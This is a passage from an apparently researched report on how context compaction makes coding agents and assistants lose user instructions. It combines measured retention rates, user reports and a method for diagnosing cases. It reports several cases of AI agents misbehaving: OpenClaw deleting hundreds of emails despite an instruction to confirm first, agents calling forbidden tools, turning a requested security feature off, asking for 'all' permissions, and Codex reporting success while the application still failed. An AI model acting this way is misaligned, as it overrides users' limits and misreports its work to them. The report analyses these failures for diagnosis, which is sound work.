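Models tend to obey an outdated instruction when the context presents it as current. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) tested seven models on five conversations in which a user cancelled or changed a rule. Given the conversation, the models followed the old rule in 1 of 35 cases. When the researchers inserted an outdated list of active rules, the models followed the old rule in 26 of 35 cases, and with an updated list they followed it in none. Because the researchers inserted the outdated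 list themselves, the result shows how harmful it can be to restore an old instruction, but not how often summarizers do so.

### Why the summarizer has to guess

In the constructed session, the summarizer runs an hour before the agent tries to add an index, so the rule about migrations no longer seems relevant.

Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue the task. It can often continue without the rules, which matter only for doing the task correctly. This is a hypothesis, but it fits their finding that summarizers dropped rules even though the prompt explicitly called for constraints that should persist.

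A summary tailored to the current step might not help with later ones. *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later* (2026) shortened reading passages to favor one known question, then asked other questions about the same passages. The tailored versions beat random deletion on the known question, but the researchers detected no average advantage on the others. Those questions benefited only when they depended on the same evidence as the known question.

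Summaries are especially likely to lose rules that are rarely needed. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) points out that training a model to compact usually rewards average performance, while small memories fail on unusual questions. The folder rule might matter once in a hundred steps. If the summarizer drops it as unimportant and the summary replaces the record, the omission is permanent.

*Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an alternative system that stores the history in blocks and waits for the user's next request before selecting from them, because their relevance to that request can't be assessed earlier. This would help if the user's next message mentioned migrations, but less if it were "make the report faster", which doesn't indicate that a rule about migrations applies. It also can't help when the context fills up mid-task,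 which is when most compactions in Codex and Claude Code begin.

### What the theory adds

Tirmazi and colleagues describe compaction as a game with a fixed order of moves. It starts with a history of items such as error messages, design decisions and instructions. The compaction method then produces a text within a set size limit. After that, a question arrives, and the model has to answer it from that text alone. The designer may know which questions are possible, and even how likely each one is, but not which one will be asked.

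The game has two versions. In *selection*, such as dropping old messages, the method keeps some of the old items, and the length of each counts toward the limit. In *generation*, such as writing a summary, the method can write anything that fits, including new wording.

Their main theorem connects generation to an established problem in computer science, in which Alice has the history and can send Bob one message. Bob then receives a question and must answer it without asking Alice anything. According to the theorem, the shortest message that keeps Bob's error below a chosen level is exactly as long as the shortest compacted text that keeps a model's error below that level. Known limits on how short Alice's message can be therefore apply to the text that any summarizer produces.

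Their example is a project's list of outside software packages. A user might later ask whether any of them appears on a list of packages with known security flaws. Since the user could name any package, the summary has to identify the project's packages exactly. For 256 packages out of about four million (2²²), that takes at least 256 × (22 − 8) = 3,584 bits. Storing the list directly takes 256 × 22 = 5,632 bits, so even a perfect summary saves at most about 36% of the space.

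A generated summary can sometimes take much less space than a selection of the original messages. For example, if any combination of 1,024 known items might be present, a generated checklist can record which ones are present in 1,024 bits, one per item. Selection keeps the items themselves, which takes 10,240 bits if all are present, at 10 bits each. However, a generated summary can also change what a correction means, such as by turning an order into a preference. Selecting whole messages avoids this because it leaves their wording unchanged. Both methods can omit a correction, keep it without the message it answers, or keep a request without its withdrawal.

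The theorem rests on assumptions that real sessions don't fully meet:

- It covers a single compaction.
- It counts the information that a text must contain, and doesn't guarantee that a language model can write or decode the ideal text.
- It assumes that the question doesn't depend on the summary. In a coding session it often does, because the agent reads the summary before choosing its next step. In the constructed session, it is the line about the slow query that sends the agent towards the migrations folder.

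Tirmazi and colleagues also tested how far one real summarizer falls short of the ideal. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a list of 15,000 web addresses, told it that later questions would ask only whether a given address was on the list, and compacted the conversation through Anthropic's own service. The summaries were about 1,800 characters long and described the list in general terms, such as by mentioning its many phishing links. The model then got 50–56% of the questions wrong, no better than chance. A standard data structure of the same size would have been wrong about a third of the time. With the whole list still in context, the model was wrong 2% of the time.

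A few short corrections are much easier to preserve than 15,000 arbitrary addresses, and space is a real obstacle only in extremely short summaries. When Chen reduced the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that preserved the rule fell from 88% to 23%. Even at 300 words, which left ample room for a one-sentence rule, about one summary in eight lacked it.

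## Reports of corrected errors returning after compaction

Many users have posted reports of an agent dropping an agreed rule or reopening finished work soon after a compaction. The eight reports below come from users of Claude Code, Cursor and Codex and date from December 2025 to about August 2026. Most concern standing instructions or the state of the task. None documents the full sequence in which a user corrects the agent mid-session, the summary omits the correction, and the agent repeats the mistake.

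### Claude Code

*Context Loss and How to Prevent It* (Pant, 2025) describes converting a large JavaScript project to the newer async/await style. Pant told Claude Code early on to use that style consistently, so this was an upfront rule, not a correction. Dozens of files later, Claude Code compacted the session. Pant then asked it to add the rule to CLAUDE.md. It did so correctly, but still used a different style in the final batch of files.

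Pant blames compaction, and guesses that the summary recorded the convention without connecting it to the remaining files. But in Pant's account, the agent wrote the rule into CLAUDE.md after the compaction and before violating it. Unless a second compaction happened in between, the rule was back in the context when the agent broke it, so it seems more likely that the agent ignored the rule than that compaction removed it.

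In *Stop Claude Code from Lobotomizing Itself Mid-Task*, an undated post about 2026 versions, Paterson describes a session that Claude Code compacted three hours into a change across many files. The agent then proposed modifying a file that Paterson had finished an hour earlier, and no longer followed a constraint that Paterson had repeated twice. People often repeat a constraint because the agent has broken it, so this may be the closest of these accounts to a lost correction. However, Paterson does not say what the constraint was or show the summary, and mentions no reply from Anthropic.

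The same post gives a reason for caution about blaming compaction, since the agent also seems to break a rule that is in its context. Paterson's CLAUDE.md file, which Claude Code reloads after compaction, tells the agent to use a template for any plan with three or more steps. Paterson estimates that it complies "maybe 70% of the time".

One Claude Code user, Hammer, did read the compaction summaries. In June 2026, Hammer's *Claude Code Chose a Stock Ticker Over Someone's Life. We Investigated* described software that connects several agents to a shared chat room. The software inserted a rule into each session telling agents to stay silent when a message was for another agent. Agents followed the rule in short sessions, but after compaction they answered messages meant for others.

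Hammer then inserted various test rules, filled the sessions with 1,694 lines of real chat logs, and checked the summaries. They kept a ban on recommending Tesla stock but lost an instruction to greet a user called bob with a heart, even though the rule included a warning that forgetting would give him a cardiac event. Hammer concludes that prohibitions survive better than instructions about style. The post doesn't give the number of runs per rule, so chance may explain some of the differences.

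Hammer also found that a summary is easy to misread. Some early tests looked like successes because "@bob" appeared in the summary, but the summary was describing the agent's reactions to the @ sign, which Claude Code uses to refer to files and other agents.

Hammer later rewrote the chat-room rule as a prohibition and judged that its meaning had survived intact. The line quoted from the summary requires every response to start with the recipient's handle, but it omits the instruction to stay silent when a message is for someone else, which was the purpose of the rule.

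### Cursor

In April 2026, a user opened another Cursor forum thread headed *CRITICAL*, reporting that agents stopped following the user's rules after compaction. The user was running Claude Opus 4.6 and had just been required to upgrade from Cursor 2.3 to 3.0. Cursor's staff said the problem was known but denied that compaction removes rules. They said that rules stay in parts of the context that Cursor doesn't summarize, but that the model may follow them less well once a summary replaces the chat history.

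The user objected that the same model had worked well all week in the older version. Asked to assess itself, the model listed several violations, such as calling a forbidden tool and deleting unrelated lines from a file. It had also made a security feature off by default, though the user had asked in the chat for it to be on. In a second thread, *I just upgraded 2.3 to 3.0*, the user wrote of the model and its rules: "It knows them - it just ignores them!"

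Staff then acknowledged that version 3.0 passes rules to the model differently. The user's agent pointed out that the rules were introduced with an instruction to follow them "if appropriate". The user, who by now doubted the original diagnosis, explained that compaction had seemed responsible because the problem first became noticeable then. The upgrade is the better explanation, though nobody in the thread tested it.

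The best-confirmed loss also comes from Cursor. OmryA (2026) reported in *After context summarization, the agent loses active Skills and tool-usage knowledge* on a session of 1 July 2026 in which the agent ran commands in a sandbox that blocked most network access. The output of a failed command had indicated that the agent should rerun it with the full_network permission, and the agent had used that permission correctly. After Cursor summarized the conversation, a similar command failed. The agent retried it unchanged, tried an unrelated approval mechanism, and requested "all" permissions before returning to full_network.

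Cursor's staff confirmed the cause. The list of available permissions is in the context on every turn, but summarization had removed the hint to use this particular one, which was in the earlier command's output. They added that skills the agent reads mid-session become part of the summary text, so the agent may know that a skill exists but stop applying its steps. The hint came from a tool, not the user, so this wasn't a user correction. But it was similar because the agent had made an error, found the fix, and kept the lesson only in the conversation.

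### Codex

The Codex accounts are mostly about goals and finished work. In *Codex Desktop repeatedly loses the original acceptance goal after compaction*, from about August 2026, a user examined the stored records of 15 tasks and counted 912 compactions, 226 of them in a single task. Codex would start by working toward a result the user wanted to see in the application. After compaction, it gave more attention to minor problems raised by its subagents (helper agents that do part of the work). It then reported success while the application still failed.

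In one task, the later compacted history began with a fragment of a user message, followed by status reports from subagents. The records didn't show which requirements Codex had kept. The poster asked OpenAI's engineers whether Codex stores the user's objective outside the conversation, but the first replies came from other users.

At about the same time, Doom666 reported in *Codex got stuck in a 9-hour loop* that they had asked Codex for a small change to a project. For about nine hours, Codex repeatedly announced fixes and compacted the session, sometimes reopening problems it had already solved. The loop used up Doom666's entire weekly allowance. Doom666 later made the same request in a new chat in the same project, and Codex finished it quickly. Forum members replied but didn't identify the cause.

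The model could evidently do the task in the new chat with the same project files, which suggests that the old conversation caused the trouble. But starting a new chat removed everything in that conversation at once, so the result doesn't show whether the summary lacked something important or too much old material remained.

In *Automatic compaction does not trigger task-state recovery*, SHINTARO reported that Codex often repeated work or continued from wrong assumptions after compaction. When told to review the files and earlier work, it reconstructed the state of the task and carried on correctly. The information was still available, but the agent hadn't looked for it without being told.

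### The OpenClaw incident

The best-known report of this kind concerns OpenClaw, a personal assistant rather than a coding agent. On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, posted that OpenClaw was deleting her email although she had told it to "confirm before acting". Willison (2026) reproduces the post, in which Yue says she couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini.

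According to TechBriefly (2026), she had asked the agent to suggest emails to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". This was a standing instruction given in advance, so losing it wouldn't count as losing a correction. The agent had performed well for weeks on a test inbox, but it deleted more than 200 emails from her main inbox.

Yue attributed the failure to compaction. According to Particle.news' *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails*, she said that her large inbox had triggered compaction, which caused the agent to lose her instruction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* presents this explanation as fact. The AI-generated entry in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) describes the agent as ignoring the instruction, which is a different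 failure from losing it.

Yue's explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't confirm it without the compaction summary. CoClaw, a site about OpenClaw, notes that the product's documentation doesn't independently confirm it either. Screenshots show the agent admitting that it had violated her instructions. This admission is weak evidence that the instructions were still in its context, because the agent could have learned of them from Yue's complaints.

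Compaction also doesn't explain why she couldn't stop the agent. She sent the messages telling it to stop during the deletions, so an earlier compaction can't have removed them. Wang and colleagues modelled their inbox experiment on this incident, which let them examine the summaries and repeat the session many times.

### What user reports can establish

These accounts show that agents in all three products lose rules or progress around the time of a compaction. Readers can't estimate from them how often this happens, because people seldom post when a correction survives.

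In a long session, an error that returns soon after a compaction is weak evidence that the compaction caused it. In one task with many compactions, the Codex user found a median interval of 42.5 minutes between them. If compactions came at regular intervals of that length, an error unrelated to compaction would still occur about 21 minutes after one, on average.

Users may also notice these failures more than other kinds. *The most hated part of Claude Code is compaction. But why?*, a researcher's February 2026 post, argues that losing a minor constraint may barely change the model's overall behavior. The loss can still seem like a massive failure to a user who expects the agent to respect everything in the conversation.

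The companies have investigated some complaints with data that users don't have. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that a bug made Claude Code "seem forgetful and repetitive" between 26 March and 10 April 2026. Once a session had been idle for more than an hour, the harness discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every later turn, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its choices. The bug was unrelated to compaction, but users could easily have blamed compaction for its effects, and Anthropic's engineers took more than a week to find the cause.

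OpenAI's investigation partly supported its users' reports. Writing for the Codex team in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) said internal tests had confirmed that performance declines as a session is compacted more times. The team changed Codex to avoid repeatedly summarizing old summaries. It also found unrelated faults, including older hardware that performed slightly worse and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence. The tests measured general performance, so they don't show how much of the decline came from lost instructions.

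### Other causes of the same symptom

A model may ignore a rule that is still in its context. In *Always Rules Intermittently Fail in Long Sessions in Cursor 49.6*, a user set a permanent rule to put a header on every reply and then sent a series of short requests. The header appeared only in the second and fifth of 20 replies. If a summary had erased the rule, the header probably would not have reappeared in single replies. *Cursor is ignoring even the most simple rules in iteration development approach* includes advice to repeat critical rules after three or four turns, which is usually well before a session needs compaction.

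Conflicting instructions can also cause a corrected error to return. Anthropic warns that Claude may choose arbitrarily between contradictory instructions. If a user corrects the agent in the chat but leaves an outdated line in CLAUDE.md, that line returns word for word after compaction, while the correction may survive only as a paraphrase in the summary. The agent could then go back to the old behavior.

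Sometimes the harness fails to load a rule at all. Cursor's staff told the user who had upgraded to version 3.0 about a known bug that does this. According to a reply in *Cursorrules getting ignored*, rules are ignored because added code or files can push them out of a full context. That conflicts with the April 2026 explanation that rules always stay, perhaps because the replies describe different versions.

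A compaction that fails outright is easier to recognize. In *Codex client crash*, the user saw an error message about an unknown parameter, and the session became unusable.

A correction can also fail before any compaction. In *Codex “Stop” works, but task resumes old plan and ignores new instruction*, a user stopped the agent and typed new constraints, but Codex returned to the old plan and repeated the same failing step. The user suspected that the earlier run had resumed, or that the new message had never reached it.

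Finally, the model may have a habit of making a particular mistake. A user in *Why does Codex repeat the same mistakes?* kept seeing Codex run package-manager commands without the permissions they needed, until a line in AGENTS.md stopped this. An agent can also make a mistake out of habit, stop when corrected, and start again because the correction is lost.

### How to diagnose a single case

Separating these causes takes the transcript, the compacted context and, ideally, several reruns:

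1. Find the correction and the repeated error in the saved transcript. Check that a compaction happened between them and that the agent followed the correction until then. If the agent was already breaking it, compaction is probably not the main cause.
2. Read everything the harness put into the context after compaction, including the summary, any copied user messages and the instruction files. Check whether the whole rule is there. A familiar word is not enough, as Hammer's "@bob" tests showed.
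3. Read on from the compaction to the error. The agent may have come across the rule again, as in Pant's session, or a conflicting one.
4. Restore the project's files to their state just after the compaction and run the agent from there several times. Then do the same with the correction added to the context and nothing else changed.

A single rerun proves little because a model's output varies. If the error returns in eight of ten runs without the correction and in one of ten with it, the missing correction is the likely cause. If it returns in eight of ten runs without the correction and in seven of ten with it, the correction has little effect even when it is present, and better summaries wouldn't help much.

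The position of the restored correction also matters, because a reminder in the newest message may influence the model more than the same sentence in the middle of a summary. A test of what a better summary would have achieved should therefore put the correction in the summary itself. Additional runs from the uncompacted history would show whether the agent would have complied without compaction, but the context window may have little room left for them.

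OmryA had the agent reload its skills after each summarization, which is close to the fourth step, and reported that the problem became noticeably less severe. That supports the diagnosis, although OmryA gave no counts.

The likely causes should leave different evidence:

| Cause | Compacted context | Transcript | Reruns with the correction restored |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Compaction lost the correction | Correction missing or weakened | Agent complied before compaction but not after | Error becomes rare |
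| Model ignored the correction | Correction present and clear | Agent may also have broken it before compaction | Little change |
| Instruction file did not load | Rule missing, although the file contains it | New sessions may fail in the same way | Error becomes rare |
| Another instruction conflicted | Both instructions present | Agent may cite the other instruction | Error may persist until the user removes the conflict |
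| Compaction failed | No usable summary | Error message, or the session stops | Not possible until compaction works |

Users can't always get this evidence. Anthropic describes Claude Code's summarization as hidden in the terminal, but a commenter in *Customizing how Cursor summarizes context* says that pressing Ctrl+O reveals the summary, and asks Cursor for the same feature. The user who opened that thread could see only that Cursor had reduced about 190,000 tokens of conversation to about 1,000. With a request ID, Cursor's staff can see on the server whether rules reached the context, so they asked the user who had upgraded to version 3.0 for one. They also asked whether the failure occurred at the start of a new chat, because a failure at that point would rule out compaction.

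The encrypted block that OpenAI's servers return to Codex also makes it harder to tell why a corrected error returned. According to *Codex CLI Context Compaction* (2026), the encryption is deliberate and stops anyone from tampering with the summary on the user's machine. A user can restate the correction in a new message and compare several runs with and without that message. But if restating the correction works, the user still won't know whether the block had lost it or the model only needed a reminder.

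## How many user instructions survive compaction

Several research groups measured in 2026 how often summaries lose user instructions, which user reports can't show. Their results vary widely. In real coding sessions, about four in five instructions were kept in the next summary, while in one set of controlled tests the average was about one in six. Both figures cover user instructions in general, not corrections specifically.

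### Real coding sessions

The best evidence about everyday use comes from Salle and colleagues. They took 44 sessions with at least one compaction from Baumann and colleagues' SWE-chat dataset and had Claude Sonnet 5 list the constraints that the user had stated before the compaction. A constraint had to be explicit, specific enough for the agent to violate later, and still in force, which excluded requests the agent had already dealt with, such as opening a file. This produced the 269 constraints mentioned earlier, or about six per session.

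Sonnet 5 classified 81% of the constraints as preserved and 19% as lost, based only on the next compaction summary. GPT-5.6 Sol, using the same comparison, classified 24.5% as lost. The two models' classifications matched for 239 of the 269 constraints. For 22 of the other 30, GPT-5.6 Sol classified the constraint as lost and Sonnet 5 classified it as preserved.

The losses depended heavily on the kind of constraint. The summaries lost only 6.2% of feature requirements, which specify what to build and were the largest group. They lost 35.9% of process instructions, which concern how the agent should work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% of scope exclusions, such as "don't touch X". Without feature requirements, overall retention falls from 81% to 74%.

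Some of these groups are small. The summaries lost 14 of 39 process instructions (95% confidence interval about 23% to 52%). For feature requirements, the interval is about 3% to 13%. The intervals don't overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, although several constraints often came from the same session and shared a summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts showed the same gap.

In this sample, prohibitions were among the constraints that summaries lost most often. Hammer, the Claude Code user who tested rules in a chat room, had concluded from a smaller sample that prohibitions survive better than instructions about style.

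### What the agent can recover from its files

Salle and colleagues relate this pattern to their point that an agent can recover its progress from files but can't recover the user's rules that way. This explains why some losses do more harm than others. It doesn't fully explain why summaries lose one kind of instruction more often, because Sonnet 5 judged only the summaries, so the files couldn't have affected its verdicts.

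A more direct reason may be that summaries mostly list the work an agent has done. If the agent has built an export that writes one row at a time, the summary will probably mention it, which also preserves the requirement. But if the agent has followed an instruction to leave the migrations folder alone, there is no work to list, so the summary may omit the instruction.

There is good evidence that files preserve an agent's progress. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used coding tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped a successful run partway through and gave the agent only as many steps to finish as the original run had taken from that point. With three quarters of the work done, the agent finished 71.9% of the tasks using the files without the history or a summary, and 86.1% when it also had a summary. When it had to start again from the original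 project, it finished only 15.6%.

Success on web research tasks fell when compaction came later, because the agent's findings existed only in the conversation. Even with a summary, the agent finished 52.9% of these tasks when compaction came a quarter of the way through, and 34.6% when it came three quarters of the way through. On coding tasks, success rose from 64.0% to 86.1% between the same two points.

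The benchmark always kept the original task text word for word, so these results concern the agent's progress, not whether the user's instructions survive. They do suggest that a coding agent can recover from a poor summary well enough that the user doesn't notice anything missing.

### Controlled tests with inserted instructions

Real sessions differ in too many ways to show what causes a loss. Wang and colleagues therefore inserted the same instructions into many long histories and checked which ones survived. They wrote 15 standing instructions, three for each of five types:

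- *Action* instructions limit what the agent may do, such as drafting emails but never sending them.
- *Information* instructions limit what it may reveal or read, such as the user's phone number.
- *Process* instructions govern how it reaches an answer, such as always searching the web first.
- *Preference* instructions settle a choice between equally valid options, such as metric or imperial units.
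- *Output* instructions govern the form of the reply, such as using only bullet points.

The researchers used histories of about 100,000 tokens from three settings. Each tool-use history joined about seven agent sessions, each chat history joined about 128 separate conversations on related topics, and each research history was one continuous session. Pairing 50 histories with 15 instructions gave 750 cases per summarizer in each setting. In the main test, the instruction appeared once, in the first user message, after the words "For the rest of this session".

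GPT-5.4 judged whether each summary still contained the instruction. A person who labeled 50 of the summaries without seeing its verdicts agreed with it every time. The summarizers that wrote summaries retained the following shares:

| Summarizer | Prompt | Tool use | Research | Chat |
| :- | :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Anthropic | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Anthropic | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
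| gpt-oss-120b | Anthropic | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Pi | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Anthropic | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Pi | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The prompt labeled "Anthropic" comes from the company's developer documentation and isn't the one Claude Code uses. It calls for the current state, next steps and anything else helpful, but doesn't mention constraints. "Pi" is the OpenClaw template described earlier. GPT-5.4-mini worked on fewer cases, with longer histories of about 220,000 tokens.

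Wang and colleagues report that summarizers retained 17% of the inserted instructions on average. This matches the plain average of the 18 figures in the table combined with six from two methods that don't write summaries. One keeps only the last five turns, and the other deletes individual tokens. Both lost nearly all the instructions, as expected for the first, since the instruction was in the opening message. Coding agents mostly rely on written summaries, and the average for written summaries alone is 23%, ranging from 9% for the three open-weight models together to 50% for GPT-5.4-mini.

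The chat histories are an especially harsh test because a summarizer could reasonably assume that an instruction at the start of 128 joined conversations no longer applies. But the open-weight models also did badly on the research histories, which were continuous, so the joins can't fully explain the poor results. It also made little difference whether the summarizer was reading its own work. The research histories came from gpt-oss-120b, which still retained only 8.4% with the Anthropic prompt.

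### Instructions from coding projects

Wang and colleagues also tested instructions that people had written for real software projects. They searched GitHub issues (public bug reports and change requests) for phrases such as "do not", "keep the same" and "out of scope". Language models and then the researchers checked the results, which left 126 constraints. One was that developers should ignore certain errors about sending tracing data. The researchers paired each constraint with a coding session of 90,000 to 110,000 tokens in which an agent had worked on the issue.

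Summaries by gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt retained the most of these constraints, at 28.6%. The other written summaries retained 21.4% to 27.4%. This test didn't include GPT-5.4-mini. The issue was the only user message in each session, so these were also upfront instructions, not corrections.

Keeping only the last five turns retained 17.5% of the constraints, even though those turns no longer included the issue, because the agents had sometimes restated a constraint while working. Similarly, an agent that restates a user's correction, for example by replying "I'll use employee_id from now on", could make the correction more likely to reach the summary.

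The inbox experiment described earlier also used gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt. Five of its 20 summaries kept the user's instruction to wait before deleting anything, which falls within the same range.

### Length and position

Wang and colleagues found that open-weight models' retention in the tool-use setting reached about 90% when the history was 10,000 tokens long, compared with at most 36% at 100,000 tokens.

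The summaries hardly grew with the history. In the tool-use setting, gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt wrote 533 tokens on average for a 10,000-token history and 631 for a 100,000-token one. It compressed the short history about 19-fold and the long one about 158-fold, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of a longer history from that of heavier compression. This matters when applying the results to products, because products compress by different amounts. In Anthropic's illustration of Claude Code, the summary is about 12% as long as the conversation, which is only about eightfold compression. Composer's summaries in Cursor, at about 1,000 tokens, are closer to the conditions of the test.

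Most summarizers retained later instructions better. With the Pi prompt in the tool-use setting, gpt-oss-120b retained 36% of instructions from the first user message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last message before compaction. When the researchers halved the history, these figures rose to 59%, 70% and 81%. They attribute the pattern to the distance between an instruction and the request for a summary, which comes at the end. Halving the history shortens this distance a lot for the first message and hardly at all for the last.

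This should favor corrections over rules from the opening message at first, because a correction made ten minutes before compaction is near the end of the history. But by the next compaction, any trace of it in the old summary will be near the beginning.

### Repetition, wording and type

When gpt-oss-120b summarized chat histories with the Anthropic prompt, it kept instructions more often if they were repeated. Retention rose quickly between one and ten mentions and leveled off by about 30, though few users would correct an agent that many times.

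Emphatic wording also raised retention. In the tool-use setting, the same summarizer and prompt retained 9.1% of plainly worded instructions. Adding "For the rest of this session" raised this to 18.5%, adding "This is an important constraint" raised it to 22.0%, and adding both raised it to 24.1%. With the Pi prompt, retention was 24.4% for plain wording and 36% to 38% with one or both phrases.

A correction such as "Use employee_id, not id" resembles the plain version. The instructions tested for the main results in the table above all included the phrase about the rest of the session, so those results may overstate how often rules that users type in passing survive compaction.

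Process instructions had the lowest average retention with every summarizer, which agrees with the results from real sessions. Preferences had the highest retention with most summarizers, but the highest average for any type, across the three settings, was only 36%, for preferences with gpt-oss-120b and the Pi prompt. Each type had only three instructions, so one unusual instruction could have shifted its average.

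### The summarization prompt

In the table, the better prompt depends on the setting. In the research histories, GPT-5.4-mini retained 98.0% of instructions with the Pi prompt and 26.0% with the Anthropic prompt. In the chat histories, the Pi prompt did worse (6.7% against 28.3%), even though it has a heading for constraints.

Wang and colleagues also added a sentence to the Anthropic prompt telling the summarizer to preserve every constraint that should govern future responses. In the chat histories, this raised retention from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, but both models still lost most of the constraints.

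None of the retention tests described here used the Codex prompt.

### Many compactions in one session

Salle and colleagues tracked three rules through sessions with many compactions. They used ProgramBench, in which the agent gets a working program without its source code and has to write its own version. The opening message forbids copying the original program and accessing the internet, and requires an original implementation. At each compaction, the OpenCode harness replaced the whole conversation, including this message, with a summary, so a rule stayed in the context only if the summary restated it.

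On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth, 2.41 from the fifteenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth. Claude Sonnet 5 counted the missing rules and probably undercounted them somewhat. One of the researchers checked 110 summaries without seeing Sonnet 5's verdicts and disagreed 21 times. In 16 of those cases, Sonnet 5 had counted a missing rule as present.

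The agents summarized their own work, and the differences between them were large:

| Summarizer | Average rules missing, out of three | Summaries missing at least one rule | Summaries missing all three |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 90% | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 99% | 80% |

These averages correspond to retention rates of 83% for Claude Opus 4.6, 41% for GPT-5.4 and 9% for GPT-5.3-Codex. All three models received the same prompt.

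Losses do accumulate, but the rise from 0.92 to 2.65 between the first summary and the thirtieth probably exaggerates how quickly any single model loses the rules. The models that lost the most rules also compacted most often. At the lowest trigger tested, GPT-5.3-Codex compacted about 28 times per run across the benchmarks and Claude Opus 4.6 about five times, so the thirtieth summaries must come mostly from the GPT models.

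The results also depend on the harness. In the Codex product, local compaction copies recent user messages into the new context, so the opening message could survive even if GPT-5.3-Codex left all three rules out of its summary.

### The Compaction Cliff

*The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2026) tested repeated compression more directly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compressed a set of texts five times in a row, aiming to halve their length each time. The compressed texts retained 53% of the safety rules after one round and 10% after five.

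The texts were 20 sets of instructions for coding agents from public GitHub repositories, not conversations. The researchers attribute the result to the prompt behind Claude Code's /compact command, but the prompt they describe is much simpler than the one published from Claude Code in December 2025. Their version tells the model to compress the text to a given number of tokens and to keep every safety rule and procedural command verbatim.

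Sonnet 4.6 lost nearly half the rules in one round despite an explicit instruction to keep them all. Lack of space doesn't explain the loss, because the researchers' own method, which identifies rules and copies them unchanged, kept every rule it identified within the same limit. The researchers cut overlong outputs short before scoring them, so some of the missing rules may have been in the text they removed.

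Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano retained 45% to 52% of user instructions after one round of compaction. The paper's discussion of limitations gives a range of 19% to 42% for single-round survival across the models, which conflicts with its results table. Heavier compression led to larger losses. When the target was a tenth of the original length, the four models retained 14% to 24%.

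If every round removed rules independently at the same rate, the first round's 53% survival rate would leave about 4% of rules after five rounds (0.53⁵). The measured figure was 10%, so an average of about 66% must have survived each of the later four rounds. Rules that survived once were apparently more likely to survive again, perhaps because they were worded more clearly or placed more prominently. Extrapolating from a single round's rate would therefore overstate the loss over a long session.

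There is little evidence on rules that survive in a weaker form, but Zerhoudi and colleagues provide some. Their automatic test checked whether a rule was preserved by looking for its key words. Two people then reviewed a sample of the results from several compression methods. They judged that 28% of the rules the test had counted as preserved were weakened, usually because heavy compression had removed a qualification.

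The researchers also found that models are worse at recognizing a rule when it is phrased as a fact. GPT-5.4-mini identified all 50 safety rules when they were phrased as orders, but only 62% when phrased as statements, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin". In a separate test on medical text, Sonnet 4.6's losses were concentrated in sentences of this kind. Users often phrase their corrections to coding agents as facts too, such as "This project uses pnpm, not npm".

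Claude Code reloads its main instruction file from disk after each compaction, so the 10% figure doesn't apply to rules in that file. Even for rules the user typed only in the chat, the test is only a rough guide. It compressed the same text repeatedly, and if every round had met its target, only about 3% of the original length would have remained. In a real session, new material arrives between compactions, and a summary doesn't have to be half as long as the one before.

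### Why 81% and 17% can both be right

The choice of summarizer could explain most of the gap in retention between real sessions and tests with inserted instructions. On ProgramBench, retention ranged from 9% to 83% across summarizers given the same rules and prompt. Salle and colleagues don't name the models that wrote the SWE-chat summaries, but the sessions ran in Claude Code, so the models were probably Anthropic's. Most of the controlled tests used much smaller open-weight models.

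Claude Code's prompt may also have helped, since in December 2025 it emphasized user messages and feedback. The Anthropic prompt in the controlled tests mentioned neither.

The instructions differed too. More than a third of the constraints from SWE-chat were feature requirements, which summaries rarely lose. Wang and colleagues inserted only standing instructions that were separate from the main task. Their tests also had somewhat stricter criteria for survival. A summary had to state the instruction, while the SWE-chat judges also accepted one that clearly implied it.

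Finally, the inserted instructions usually appeared once, at the start, and often in conversations that had been joined together. Real users give instructions throughout a session and may repeat them. This difference probably matters less than the summarizer and the prompt, because retention was still below 29% for the GitHub constraints, which came from continuous coding sessions.

For Claude Code users, 81% is the better estimate of how many instructions survive a single compaction, though about 64% is more realistic for instructions about how to work or what to leave alone. Someone running a small open-weight model with a generic prompt should expect to lose most standing instructions in a long session.

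### Newer models

The summarizers named in the retention tests were Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 and its mini and nano versions, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Gemma-4-E4B. Newer models could get better results. Salle and colleagues suggest that they may write better summaries, but their comparison can't separate the effect of better summaries from other differences in training.

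Chen and colleagues tested more recent summarizers in November 2026, but they measured whether an agent could finish its task, not whether instructions survived. Each summarizer reduced the history to about a tenth of its length. With summaries by Claude Opus 5, the agent finished 81.2% of the coding tasks it had previously solved every time, compared with 76.0% for GPT-5.6-Sol and 75.0% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

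Across coding, web research and office tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 65.5%, compared with 51.5% for the older Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Summaries seem to be improving, but even the best of the 12 summarizers, Claude Opus 5, reached only 68.5% overall. Better task completion also doesn't necessarily mean that more of the user's instructions survive.

### What the figures imply for corrections

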